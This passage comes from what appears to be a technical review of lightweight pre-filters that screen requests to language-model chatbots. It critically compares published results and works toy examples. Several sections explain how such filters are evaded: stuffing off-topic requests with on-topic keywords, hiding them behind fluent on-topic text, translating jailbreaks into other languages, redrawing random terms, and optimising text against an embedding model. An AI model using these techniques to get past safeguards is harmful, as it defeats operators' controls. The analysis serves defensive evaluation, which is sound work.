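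Without any training, GPT-4o mini did as well as the smaller detector. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, a documentation page for its guardrail software, describes a check of this kind. The developer describes the permitted business and sets a confidence threshold, and a full language model judges each request. The sample configuration uses GPT-5 and a threshold of 0.7. This check is the easiest of these to set up, but it runs a large model on every request, which a pre-filter should avoid.

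The GovTech detector works if the system prompt describes the assistant's scope well and off-topic requests look irrelevant to that description. Its high scores come from tests on requests that language models wrote. Chua and colleagues got consistent results on test sets from Gemini, Claude and Llama, which shows that the detector had learned more than patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing. Real customers make typing errors and leave sentences unfinished, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real use may differ significantly.

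Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is the best-known small encoder for attack filtering. It has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, and labels a request as benign or malicious regardless of the assistant's scope. *The Mirror Design Pattern* uses a detector of the same two sizes as its main comparison and describes it as the current "small but semantic" approach. A company can run Prompt Guard 2 without any data of its own, but the filter's accuracy depends on how closely Meta's training examples resemble the attacks it will face.

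In tests by Galinkin and Sablotny, the first Prompt Guard blocked 2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 51% of those in JailbreakHub. Meta has since retrained the model, so these rates don't apply to version 2. The gap between them is still a good reason to test any ready-made filter on a sample of one's own traffic before switching it on.

### The main model's own activations

A language model processes a request in layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier can take these as input instead of a separate embedding. This approach relies on attacks leaving a recognisable pattern in the activations even when the model complies with them.

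Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used such patterns to weaken attacks while the model was running. Their method bypasses the layers in which a jailbreak appears to take effect, so it changes the answer rather than refusing the request. On 200 held-out prompts, it suppressed 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94 of 100 harmless prompts. With only 100 jailbreaks tested, the true suppression rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 85%.

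*AttentionDefense* (2025) describes a classifier that uses a different internal signal, the weight a model gives to each part of its system prompt as it begins to answer. The classifier got better results with signals from Microsoft's Phi-2 than with those from the newer Phi-3.5-mini, on both known and new jailbreaks. Both models are small, so a company could run either one ahead of a larger main model.

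Classifiers that read the main model's activations are borderline pre-filters, because the main model has to process the request before there are any activations to read. Refusing a request therefore saves the compute needed to write an answer, but not all the compute needed to read the request. These classifiers also require access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet normally don't have.

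### Data and assumptions compared

The last column of this table gives, for each design, a kind of request that breaks its assumption.

| Design | Data needed | Assumption | Attack that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a linear SVM (PromptScreen) | Thousands of labelled attacks and harmless requests | Attackers reuse the vocabulary of past attacks | The same request in new wording or another language |
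| Centroid filter | Dozens of on-topic examples, plus some off-topic ones to set the threshold | Legitimate requests form one compact cluster, with unwanted ones outside it | An off-topic request with enough on-topic content to move it into the cluster, or a harmful request on the permitted topic |
| Codebook filter | A stored set of known attacks, plus harmless requests to set the threshold | New attacks resemble stored ones | A new kind of attack |
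| Embedding classifier | Labelled examples of both classes | Future requests resemble the training examples of their class | An unwanted request of a kind missing from the training data |
| Prototypes (JDPI) | Thousands of labelled examples to fine-tune the embedding model, build prototypes and validate | Harmful and harmless requests stay apart after fine-tuning | A harmful request from a source unlike the training data |
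| Off-topic encoder (GovTech) | Synthetic pairs of system prompts and requests, then a clear system prompt for each assistant | Unwanted requests look irrelevant to the system prompt | A request disguised as part of the assistant's job |
| Attack encoder (Prompt Guard 2) | None from the company that uses it | The supplier's training attacks resemble local ones | A new kind of jailbreak, or plain freeloading |
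| Classifier on activations | Labelled prompts and access to the model's internals | Attacks leave a recognisable pattern inside the model | An attack tuned to produce ordinary-looking activations |

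## Can an off-topic request pass by adding on-topic keywords?

Adding on-topic keywords can get an off-topic request past the filter in most of the combinations that Rzepka and colleagues tested. The headline result of their export-control study is the exception. One centroid filter refused all 336 off-topic questions, even after the researchers put five technical terms from the field in front of each one. The linear SVM, using the same embeddings, refused 51%. The paper's full tables don't support its abstract's rough conclusion that centroid filters resist keyword stuffing and trained classifiers don't.

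### The experiment

An expert who routinely handles export-control enquiries from academic researchers wrote the 86 on-topic questions, so the set is small but realistic. Rzepka and colleagues drew 86 off-topic questions at random from the Safety Boundary Test, a Japanese collection for checking whether language models refuse what they should. For off-topic testing, they used the remaining 34 questions and another 336 from a second Japanese collection, AnswerCarefully.

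Both collections mix dangerous prompts, questions on other sensitive subjects (a company's internal rules, for instance) and harmless chat. The researchers assumed that the sensitive questions would lie closer to trade security than small talk does and so be harder to refuse, which makes including them a sensible way to make the test difficult. But the researchers' stated concern is people who use the model for free, and they report no separate score for the kinds of requests those people make, such as requests for computer code.

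To simulate the attack, the researchers picked between one and five terms at random from their 6,582-term vocabulary and put them in front of each test question. They did this with five embedding models. The largest, bge-multilingual-gemma2, comes from the Beijing Academy of AI and builds on Google's Gemma 2. The other four have between about 110 million and 570 million parameters, and one of them, bert-base-japanese, is for Japanese only. These are the shares of the 336 questions that each filter refused, in per cent:

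| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | SVM, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| bge-m3 | 71 | 97 | 29 | 70 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55 | 98 | 9 | 68 |
| bert-base-japanese | 71 | 96 | 58 | 64 |
| sentence-bert-base (Japanese and English) | 78 | 89 | 20 | 57 |

Rzepka and colleagues explain the top row by calling the centroid "a kind of purity filter". They say it marks the narrow centre of a very specialised subject, so any added text that dilutes a request's focus moves the request away from that centre, even if the text comes from the right field. The SVM has only learned a boundary between export-control questions and other questions in general, and the added terms move a request across it.

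### The other four embedding models

Whether extra terms make a stuffed request easier for a centroid filter to refuse depends on the embedding model. With multilingual-e5, refusals fell from 55% with one term to 9% with five, and they also fell steeply with bge-m3 and sentence-bert. Outside the top row, only the Japanese BERT model shows even a slight sign of the purity effect. Its centroid filter refused fewer questions as the first few terms were added, then slightly more at the end.

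With five terms added, the SVM refused more than the centroid filter with four of the five embedding models on the larger test set and three of the five on the smaller one. Across all 50 combinations of embedding model, number of terms and test set, the SVM refused more in 38. The centroid filter refused more in all ten comparisons with the Gemma model and in two with Japanese BERT on the 34-question set, where one question changes the score by three points. The centroid filter therefore had a consistent advantage only when paired with Gemma.

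The headline comparison also slightly overstates that pairing's advantage, because on the larger set at five terms, Gemma is the best embedding model for the centroid filter and the worst of the five for the SVM. A company free to choose its embedding model would compare the centroid filter's 100% with the SVM's best score, 70% with bge-m3. That is still a wide margin, and an impressive result if the 100% holds up. A company that can't run Gemma, which took about ten times as long as sentence-bert on the researchers' laptop, should draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the paper's. Rzepka and colleagues suggest Japanese BERT as a compromise for weaker hardware but don't say whether to use it with the centroid filter or the SVM. On the larger set, the SVM caught more with that model at every number of terms.

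The table has no column for zero added keywords, so we can't tell how many questions got through because of the first keyword and how many would have got through anyway. The centroid filter with multilingual-e5 missed 45% of questions with one added keyword, and some of those misses could come from a badly placed threshold. It refused all 34 questions in the study's English-language test, which added no keywords. This suggests that the keywords caused the misses, but the language had changed too. The paper also gives only one figure for each combination, so we can't tell how much another random draw of keywords would have changed the results.

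### How added words move an embedding

A toy example shows how the same attack can succeed with one embedding model and fail with another. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, the centroid is (1, 0, 0) and the threshold is 0.6. An off-topic request has the embedding (0.3, 0.954, 0), which has length 1. Its similarity to the centroid is 0.30, so the filter refuses it. Suppose also that putting a term in front of a request adds the term's embedding to the request's.

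Say that the embedding model places the field's technical terms at (0.8, 0, 0.6), fairly close to the centroid. One added term moves the request to (1.1, 0.954, 0.6), and its similarity becomes

$$\frac{1.1}{\sqrt{1.1^2+0.954^2+0.6^2}}=\frac{1.1}{1.575}\approx0.70$$

The filter now admits it. Five terms raise the similarity further, to 0.81.

Another embedding model might treat a bare list of technical names as quite different from a question about the rules, and place the same terms at (0.2, 0, 0.98). Adding one term then moves the request to (0.5, 0.954, 0.98), with a similarity of 0.34. Adding five moves it to (1.3, 0.954, 4.9) and lowers the similarity to 0.25, so the extra terms make the request less likely to pass.

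More generally, let $a$ be the request's similarity to the centroid, $b$ the term's similarity to the centroid and $c$ the similarity between the request and the term. If all the embeddings have length 1, the similarity after adding $n$ copies of the term is

$$\frac{a+nb}{\sqrt{1+n^2+2nc}}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $b$, so a stuffed request ends up about as close to the topic as the keywords are, whatever the original request was. With fewer keywords, it can score higher than either the request or the keywords alone, which is why the first term in the second case raised the similarity from 0.30 to 0.34 before later terms lowered it. The Gemma centroid filter's results follow a similar pattern. On the larger set, it missed five questions with one term, three with two terms and none after that, though eight misses are too few to prove anything.

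The toy example can also reproduce the SVM's failure. An SVM trained on one on-topic example at (1, 0, 0) and one off-topic example at (0, 1, 0) scores a request by subtracting its second number from its first. The third number has no effect because the training examples don't differ in it. The original request scores 0.3 − 0.954 = −0.654, so the SVM refuses it. Each added term at (0.2, 0, 0.98) raises the score by 0.2 before rescaling, and rescaling doesn't change the sign. The fourth term therefore makes the score positive, and the SVM admits the request. The centroid filter would still refuse it by a wide margin.

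It's just as easy to construct an example where the SVM is harder to get past. Suppose the terms are at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the centroid filter's threshold is lowered to 0.5. After one term is added, the similarity is 0.59, so the centroid filter admits the request. The SVM's score is still slightly negative, so it refuses. Neither rule is inherently more robust, because the outcome depends on where the embedding model places the vocabulary and where the builder sets the threshold.

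This argument assumes that a text's embedding is roughly the sum of its parts' embeddings, and there is some evidence for that. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of 8,956 English compound words, such as "bookstore", with the sums of the embeddings of their two parts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.85 for models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for OpenAI's. With the Mistral model it was just as high for invented compounds such as "zoodough", so the model can't simply have memorised familiar words. However, two-word compounds are very different from a question with five technical terms in front of it, and addition ignores word order, which does affect real embeddings. The toy example therefore shows what can happen, but it isn't a good way to predict a refusal rate.

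Rzepka and colleagues could settle this for their own filter by using data they already have to compute the similarity of each of the 6,582 terms to the centroid. If nearly all the terms fall well below the threshold under Gemma and well above it under multilingual-e5, the purity explanation is right for Gemma and the reason it fails elsewhere is clear.

### Would the filter still admit an exporter?

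A refusal rate of 100% could also mean that the filter refuses too much. The study can't rule that out, because the researchers had no legitimate questions left over to test.

They chose the threshold for accuracy on all 172 training questions, and a filter that refused everything would get only half of those right, so the extreme case is unlikely. But the paper doesn't report the accuracy they reached, and a threshold that suits the questions used to compute the centroid may not suit new ones.

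A filter can make this kind of error often and still have a good catch rate. Before its special training, the larger encoder tested by Chua and colleagues caught 93% of off-topic requests, but the share of its refusals that were mistaken implies that it also refused roughly 82% of legitimate requests. A test with only off-topic requests would have made it look like one of the better filters.

If the purity explanation is right, the filter may also reject legitimate questions that contain many technical terms, because those terms dilute the question's similarity to the topic. The on-topic questions printed in the paper are short and plain, but real exporters also ask about a named machine with a named component made of a named alloy. In the toy example, a legitimate question at (0.9, 0.436, 0) has a similarity of 0.90 to the centroid. Adding two terms, each at (0.2, 0, 0.98), lowers its similarity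 to 0.54, which is below the threshold. The effect should be milder in practice because the terms in a sensible question are more closely related than random ones, but only a test on detailed legitimate questions could show how much milder.

Another reason for caution is that off-topic filters can score modestly even on queries without added keywords. *Fence* (2026), which describes a method for training small filters on synthetic examples, tested several filters on 154 legitimate and 46 off-topic queries. Without this training, Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, got 77% accuracy and a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.44. A filter that admitted all 200 queries would get the same scores. The training raised Gemma's macro F1 to 0.66, and a filter using the Nomic embedding model reached 0.54.

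### Random terms and chosen terms

The simulated attacker in the export-control study draws on an excellent vocabulary but doesn't work out which terms would be most effective. Research on email spam suggests how much difference that choice makes.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied the same trick in 2005 on two filters trained with half a million Hotmail messages. Both filters added up a weight for each word, as a linear SVM on word counts does. Random dictionary words made a spam message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages that way. Common English words helped, but it usually took about a thousand or more to get half of the blocked spam through. Words common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked much better, and with a well-chosen source, fewer than 150 were enough for either filter. When the attacker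 could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough.

Both of those filters would have passed a test that used only random words. The parallel isn't exact, because the export-control terms were picked at random from the right subject rather than from a dictionary, and embeddings don't give each word a fixed weight. Still, a vocabulary of 6,582 terms is bound to contain some that are much closer to the centroid than average, and an attacker needs only a few of them.

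An attacker may be able to get through just by retrying with new random terms. With one random term, five of the 336 questions, or about 1.5%, got past the Gemma centroid filter. If those five passed because of lucky terms, someone who kept redrawing the term would have a better than even chance of getting through within 50 tries. Redrawing would not help if the five questions would have passed with no added terms. A zero-term column would have helped here too, by showing whether they did.

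The strongest attacker knows the embedding model and tunes the added text by computer. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this attack on semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new request has a similar embedding. Among attack texts that had already worked on the language model, between 79% and 97% also reached the similarity threshold of an undefended cache. Texts tuned for one embedding model still matched under others in 23% to 65% of cases, so keeping the choice of model secret helps only partly. These attackers had to match one particular stored request, which isn't quite the same as getting near a centroid. Still, a perfect score against random terms isn't evidence that a filter can resist this kind of attacker.

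Attackers can also add more than isolated keywords. Search engines face the reverse of the freeloader problem when someone adds the words of a likely query to an unrelated page to make it rank well. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested this on five embedding models in *Illusions of Relevance*. When they put a query's keywords once at the start of an unrelated passage, the passage reached the top five search results in at most 5% of cases. Repeating the keywords three times raised that to between 13% and 32%, and repeating the whole query three times raised it to between 34% and 47%. A larger model from the same family was not reliably more resistant, so size alone probably doesn't explain Gemma's success in the export-control study.

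Mixing whole sentences worked better still. When Tamber and Lin added one random, unrelated sentence to the end of passages that answered a query well, the altered passages still reached the top five between 54% and 84% of the time. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a proper on-topic question with an off-topic request attached, and the export-control study didn't test anything like that. A top-five ranking is a harder target than a fixed threshold, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such a message would pass a pre-filter. But they suggest that fluent on-topic text hides an off-topic request better than a list of terms does.

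Replacing the embedding filter with a language model only partly solves this problem. When Tamber and Lin asked GPT-4o to grade relevance, it gave a high grade to at most 1% of the passages stuffed with keywords or queries, but also to 98% of the relevant passages that had a random sentence at the start. That is arguably correct for search, since those passages are still relevant. But a pre-filter has to refuse a message when any substantial part of it is off-topic, so grading the message as a whole is the wrong test.

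### Remedies

Rzepka and colleagues propose combining their two filters, with the SVM refusing the clear cases first and the centroid filter checking the rest. They haven't tested this, but their tables show the limits of what it could achieve. If either filter can refuse a request, the pair catches at least as many as the better filter alone and at most the sum of the two. With multilingual-e5 and five terms, the pair would catch between 68% and 77% of the larger set, so the centroid filter could add at most about nine points. With bge-m3 it would catch between 70% and 99%, depending on how many questions both filters miss. With Gemma the centroid filter already catches everything on its own. The same limits apply to false refusals, so two filters that each wrongly turn away 3% of customers would together turn away between 3% and 6%.

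Training on stuffed examples has better evidence behind it, but none of that evidence comes from the export-control filter, where it is again only a proposal. Trying it would take little work, because the researchers already have the questions and the vocabulary, and a short program could combine them into thousands of labelled examples. In the toy example, adding stuffed requests to the training data would push the SVM toward a negative weight on the third number, which it doesn't currently use.

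Researchers tested this kind of attack on spam filters in 2005. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes the experiment, in which Webb and colleagues used four filters, including an SVM. The filters reached up to 98% accuracy on ordinary mail, but between 50% and 75% on spam that contained chunks of legitimate messages. Accuracy on the disguised spam improved after the researchers retrained the filters on a collection in which half the messages were disguised. Lowd and Meek also found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining helped.

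More recently, Tamber and Lin trained two small encoders to recognise tampered passages and tested them on seven collections. The better one missed at most 0.5% of keyword-stuffed passages and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of clean ones. The other had the same training on inserted keywords and queries, and differed only in a separate part of the training, which used hateful sentences instead of ordinary ones. This change made it miss up to 12% of the passages with inserted queries and flag 13% of the clean passages from a finance collection. So the method works, but changing one part of the training data can worsen the results in another. An export-control filter could learn to treat technical vocabulary itself as a sign of an attack. To prevent this, its training data would need many legitimate questions full of technical terms, and the study has few of these.

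A defence against one form of keyword stuffing can miss another. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, extended a language-model filter to remove search queries inserted into passages. It removed nearly all the direct copies, but some reworded versions got through. With filtering in place, the model Qwen3-32B overrated 29% of passages with a directly inserted English query, 32% with a reworded one and 35% with distracting text written to look natural. It overrated 26% of untouched passages, or 23% by another figure in the paper, so the reworded queries still had an effect, but a fairly small one.

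Added keywords can disguise an off-topic request because a single embedding blends the whole message together. Scoring each part separately addresses this. Jorgensen and colleagues split each email into parts and classified it as spam if any part looked like spam. This made their filter more robust to added words than filters that scored the whole email. Their simplest version cut each email in half, and they note that a spammer could evade it by choosing where to put the padding. Their other versions grouped words by content instead of position.

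If a chatbot's filter could separate the added terms from the question, it would only have to judge the plain question, which is much easier. But the spam rule is harder to apply to a scope filter. Most parts of a legitimate email contain nothing that a spam filter would flag, whereas many innocent sentences lack the topic that a scope filter checks for. "Thank you for your help last week", for example, has nothing to do with export control. If each sentence of a legitimate message had a 3% chance of failing, independently of the others, a four-sentence message would fail 11% of the time. A builder would have to find a way to exempt greetings and background, or use a classifier that recognises off-topic requests. None of these studies tested sentence-by-sentence scoring on an embedding-based scope filter.

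Lei and colleagues tested a related idea on main models by adding an instruction to reduce the user's message to its shortest form and answer that. The instruction raised refusals of disguised off-topic questions from 28% to 75% with Phi-4 and from 4% to 37% with Llama-3.3. With Gemma-3 it barely helped, and refusals of plainly off-topic questions fell from 94% to 64%. A small language model could do the same shortening before an embedding filter scored the result, but it would have to run on every message. Shortening can also lead to more refusals of legitimate questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37% to 71%, but acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 82%.

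## Does a filter built in one language work in others?

A filter built in one language often works in others, but its error rates change. In an unfamiliar language, an attack filter tends to admit too much because translated attacks look less like the stored ones. A scope filter tends to refuse too much, since translated customer questions look less like its on-topic examples. A filter that refuses every customer who writes in another language can therefore score perfectly on a test that counts only missed attacks.

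### How translations end up close together

A multilingual embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. Developers can train one by contrastive fine-tuning, treating each sentence and its translation as a matching pair. If the training works, a filter can compare a Russian request with English examples without translating either.

A filter built in one language works better in some languages than in others. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) embedded English sentences from a Singaporean safety test called RabakBench, along with machine translations of them. With BGE-M3, one of the models in the export-control study, the average cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation was 0.80 for Malay, 0.69 for Chinese and 0.64 for Tamil. With Cohere's embed-v4.0, it was only 0.35 for Tamil. A shortage of training text is one likely cause. In *Translate,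 then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) count 605 million Russian documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, but only 5.5 million in Tamil and 280,000 in Amharic. There must be other causes too, because Chinese scored lower than Malay with BGE-M3 despite having far more text online.

A toy example shows what imperfect alignment does to a filter. Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the last one reflects the language. A stored English attack is at (1, 0, 0), a new English attack is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a harmless English request is at (0.6, 0.8, 0). The new attack has a similarity of 0.80 to the stored one and the harmless request has 0.60, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. Now suppose that translation into Arabic changes the last number from 0 to 0.5. The attack's similarity becomes

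$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2+0.6^2+0.5^2}}\approx0.72$$

and the filter admits it. The harmless request also drops, to 0.54, so a threshold of 0.65 for Arabic would separate the two again.

If (1, 0, 0) is instead the centroid of a scope filter and the request at (0.8, 0.6, 0) is a legitimate question, the filter with the same threshold of 0.75 admits the question in English but refuses it in Arabic.

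A similar shift appears in real embeddings. To refuse only about 1% of safe prompts in one dataset, Alanova and colleagues needed thresholds of 0.79 for English, 0.74 to 0.75 for Russian and Chinese, and 0.73 to 0.74 for Arabic. Using one threshold for every language therefore makes the filter stricter in some languages than in others. A message that mixes languages may get only part of the shift, so neither language's threshold quite fits it.

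If an embedding model represents a language poorly, the filter can't reliably rank harmful requests above harmless ones, so no threshold will help. Tan and colleagues trained the same small classifier on several embedding models and tested it on Tamil. With embed-v4.0, its F1 score was 3.8%. Close average alignment between languages doesn't guarantee a good filter. Snowflake's arctic-embed model had the closest English–Tamil alignment, at 0.74, but its classifier scored only 41.7%. The classifier using OpenAI's model scored highest, at 66.6%, even though that model was less well aligned in Tamil than BGE-M3.

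### English attacks in three other languages

The codebook study from April 2026 tested this kind of transfer at length, using a filter that refuses any request close enough to one of 13,811 stored English attacks. Alanova and colleagues translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, a small open translation model. They left the translation errors in, as a hurried attacker would.

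They used four benchmarks. One supplied the codebook. Another, which I call Safe-Guard for short, is a separate collection of prompt injections, many built on familiar templates. JailbreakBench and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 contain more varied harmful requests. This table shows the percentage of attacks each embedding model caught when the threshold allowed about 1% false refusals. The ranges cover all six sets of translations.

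| Benchmark | BGE-M3, English | BGE-M3, translated | E5, translated | Jina, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook's source dataset | 25.6 | 20.1–22.8 | 4.8–17.0 | 7.0–10.1 |
| Safe-Guard | 91.9 | 78.5–87.7 | 74.8–82.8 | 79.3–91.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 14.0–21.0 | 5.0–10.0 | 6.0–16.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.5–6.4 | 1.7–6.4 | 3.9–7.3 |

Unfamiliar kinds of attack are a much bigger problem for the BGE-M3 filter than unfamiliar languages. Translation lowered its score on Safe-Guard by 4 to 13 points, while switching from Safe-Guard to Aegis in the same language lowered it by 89. On Aegis, it caught slightly more of the translated attacks than of the English ones, but it missed nearly all of both.

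The choice of embedding model still matters, even when two models perform similarly in English. On the source dataset, E5 caught 24.4% of the English attacks, almost as many as BGE-M3. On M2M100's Chinese translations of the same attacks, E5 caught 4.8% and BGE-M3 caught 21.6%.

The paper's conclusion quotes catch rates of 78% to 92% for attacks built on familiar templates, but those figures are for Safe-Guard alone. The researchers put the source dataset in the same group, and there the filter caught only 20% to 26%. This seems to be because the safe prompts in that dataset also lie close to the codebook, so the filter needs a much higher threshold to let them through. Each figure in the table has its own threshold, ranging from about 0.66 to 0.81 for BGE-M3, but a company has to pick one threshold before it knows what its users will send.

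The paper also has two conflicting sets of AUCs for BGE-M3 on the translated Safe-Guard prompts, 0.847 to 0.884 in one table and 0.977 to 0.991 in another. The higher figures are almost certainly right. According to the appendix, one threshold caught 93.1% of the attacks in M2M100's Russian translations while refusing 4.6% of the safe prompts. Every looser threshold must catch at least as many attacks, so the AUC must be at least 0.954 × 0.931, or 0.888, which rules out the 0.854 in the lower set.

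### A 96.2% cut in successful jailbreaks

Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and counted how many attacks still produced harmful output. They report that the filter reduced this number by an average of 96.2% on the source dataset. That reduction is hard to reconcile with the filter catching about a quarter of those attacks at its strict threshold.

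The obvious explanation is a looser threshold. The researchers propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, and their codebook-size experiments, described earlier, appear to use it. The appendix results are consistent with this. For M2M100's Arabic, a threshold of 0.659 caught slightly more attacks than the full codebook did in those experiments, so the experiments must have used a higher threshold. For M2M100's Chinese, a threshold of 0.665 caught slightly fewer, so they must have used a lower one.

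At that threshold, the filter refuses a great many safe prompts. The last two columns below compare how many of 500 attacks were expected to pass the filter at the full-codebook catch rate with how many passed in the test on main models. The second number is calculated from the paper's figures. For example, five successful jailbreaks at a success rate of 62.5% mean that eight prompts passed the filter.

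| Language and translator | Attacks caught | Safe prompts refused | Expected to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 80% | 9 | unknown |
| Russian, Google | 91% | 55% | 46 | 4 |
| Russian, M2M100 | 82% | 44% | 92 | 8 |
| Chinese, Google | 89% | 52% | 57 | 5 |
| Chinese, M2M100 | 78% | 38% | 110 | 6 |
| Arabic, Google | 83% | 46% | 83 | 10 |
| Arabic, M2M100 | 70% | 29% | 151 | 14 |

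On this dataset, a filter with a threshold of 0.66 refuses 29% to 80% of safe prompts, and that threshold still doesn't explain the 96.2%. On the other three benchmarks, the expected and actual numbers agree for nearly all the translations. The threshold used on the source dataset may have been even lower, which would have refused more safe prompts. Or some of the 500 test attacks may have had copies in the codebook, so the filter only had to match a translation with its own original. In either case, the 96.2% is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch new attacks.

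The smaller cut of 50.0% on Safe-Guard is the better result, because the filter refused at most 1.8% of the safe prompts there. The Safe-Guard results also show that a catch rate can overstate how much a filter helps. When M2M100 translated the attacks into Russian, the filter caught about 71% of them, but successful jailbreaks of Qwen3-4B fell by only 53%, from 94 to 44, because the attacks it missed were more likely than average to work.

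On JailbreakBench, the filter cut successful jailbreaks by 43.7% on average and refused 32% to 46% of the translated safe prompts. A filter that refused 40% of all requests at random would do about as well. On Aegis, the filter cut successful jailbreaks by 18.6% and refused 7% to 12% of safe prompts.

Some of the counts behind these averages look like copying errors because they are identical for two different models. With M2M100's Arabic translations, Llama and GPT-3.5 both have 161 successes before filtering and 7 after on the source dataset, and 136 before and 49 after on Safe-Guard.

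### English questions for a Japanese filter

The export-control study tested a scope filter across languages. Rzepka and colleagues used DeepL to translate their 34 off-topic test questions into English, checked the translations by hand and sent them to the filters they had built on Japanese examples. These are the percentages refused:

| Embedding model | Centroid | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| bert-base-japanese | 100 | 100 |
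| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 100 | 100 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 100 | 97 |
| bge-m3 | 82 | 97 |
| sentence-bert-base | 79 | 97 |

The SVM missed at most one question with any model. The centroid filter missed six with BGE-M3 and seven with sentence-bert. With only 34 questions, a filter that misses one in 12 on average would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

The Japanese-only BERT model in the first row of the table did as well as Gemma. This undermines Rzepka and colleagues' view that the results confirm that most of these models place equivalent ideas together across languages. The researchers call BERT's perfect score "more natural", presumably because all English is unfamiliar input to it. If so, it would reject an exporter's question in English just as readily as a question about ADHD.

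Good alignment can lower a filter's score on this test. If a model places an English question exactly where its Japanese version would go, the filter makes the same mistake it would have made in Japanese. This may have happened with BGE-M3. Its centroid filter refused 82% of the 34 questions in English and a similar 79% of their Japanese versions with one keyword added. There is no score for the plain Japanese questions, so the cause remains uncertain.

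The researchers did not test whether the filters admit legitimate questions in English. Some of the academics who send export-control enquiries in Japan surely write in English. Translating on-topic questions that were not used to build the filter would show whether each model can recognise relevant questions in English or rejects English regardless of topic. A builder who wants to serve both languages could then compute a separate English centroid, with its own threshold, from translated examples.

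### Guard models and main models

A company can also use a guard model that its supplier trained on many languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such family and tests it on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of prompts for measuring toxicity, in ten named languages and 30 others. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) prints F1 scores on the same collection for several guard models, including these:

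| Guard model | English | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict mode) | 92.1 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 75.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |

WildGuard scores best in English but does very badly in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 is the most consistent across languages, but only because its English score is low too. The smallest Qwen3Guard (0.6B parameters) scores about 90 in English and 72 to 73 in the other languages. (The paper prints its row twice, with slightly different figures.) The 8B version does no better than the 4B one. All these scores are for detecting toxicity, so a guard model that recognises Arabic insults may still miss jailbreaks in that language.

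African languages remain difficult for guard models. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that models from every family it tested scored highest in English, and called English results "a deceptive ceiling" for low-resource languages. Qwen-3.1 (8B), for example, scored 98.56 on the English test.

The safety of main models, meanwhile, now varies less between languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test, MultiJail, with 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili at rates within one percentage point of their rates in widely used languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used the same prompts on 61 model configurations and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The paper traced some of the most extreme results to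 severe mistranslations.

The codebook study contains a similar sign. Without a filter, Qwen3-4B gave harmful output for 14 of 500 English attacks, 60 of the Russian versions made with Google Translate and 214 of those made with M2M100. The choice of translator affected the number of harmful outputs more than the change from English to Russian did.

Someone seeking harmful content therefore gains less than before by switching languages, at least against a leading model. A freeloader probably gains more, because a model that works well in many languages will write useful code for requests in any of them, so the language gap is still worth closing for a scope filter.

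### Training on the way people write

Tan and colleagues at Singapore's GovTech built LionGuard 2, a filter for harmful content that uses a small neural network to classify OpenAI's embeddings. Its 26,207 training texts are mostly comments from Singaporean forums, many of them in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other local languages. Almost none are purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil.

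On RabakBench, the filter scored an F1 of 88.1% for Singlish, 87.8% for Chinese, 78.4% for Malay and 66.6% for Tamil. (The paper's tables disagree about which score is for Chinese and which is for Malay. Thian's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* reports figures that support this order.) OpenAI's moderation service scored 64.0% for Singlish and 7.4% for Tamil. The local comments contributed most to the filter's performance. Training on them alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English datasets alone and 81.5% for both together. A filter for mixed-language messages should therefore be trained on such messages.

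LionGuard 2 is much less accurate in Tamil than in Chinese or Malay. Native speakers wrote 391 cases to test it, some of them deliberately tricky, and its accuracy was 85.5% in Chinese, 79.5% in Malay and 40.7% in Tamil. Two-thirds of the Tamil cases were unsafe, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 66.7%. Thian describes LionGuard 2 as slightly behind commercial products in Tamil, but on this evidence that description understates its weakness.

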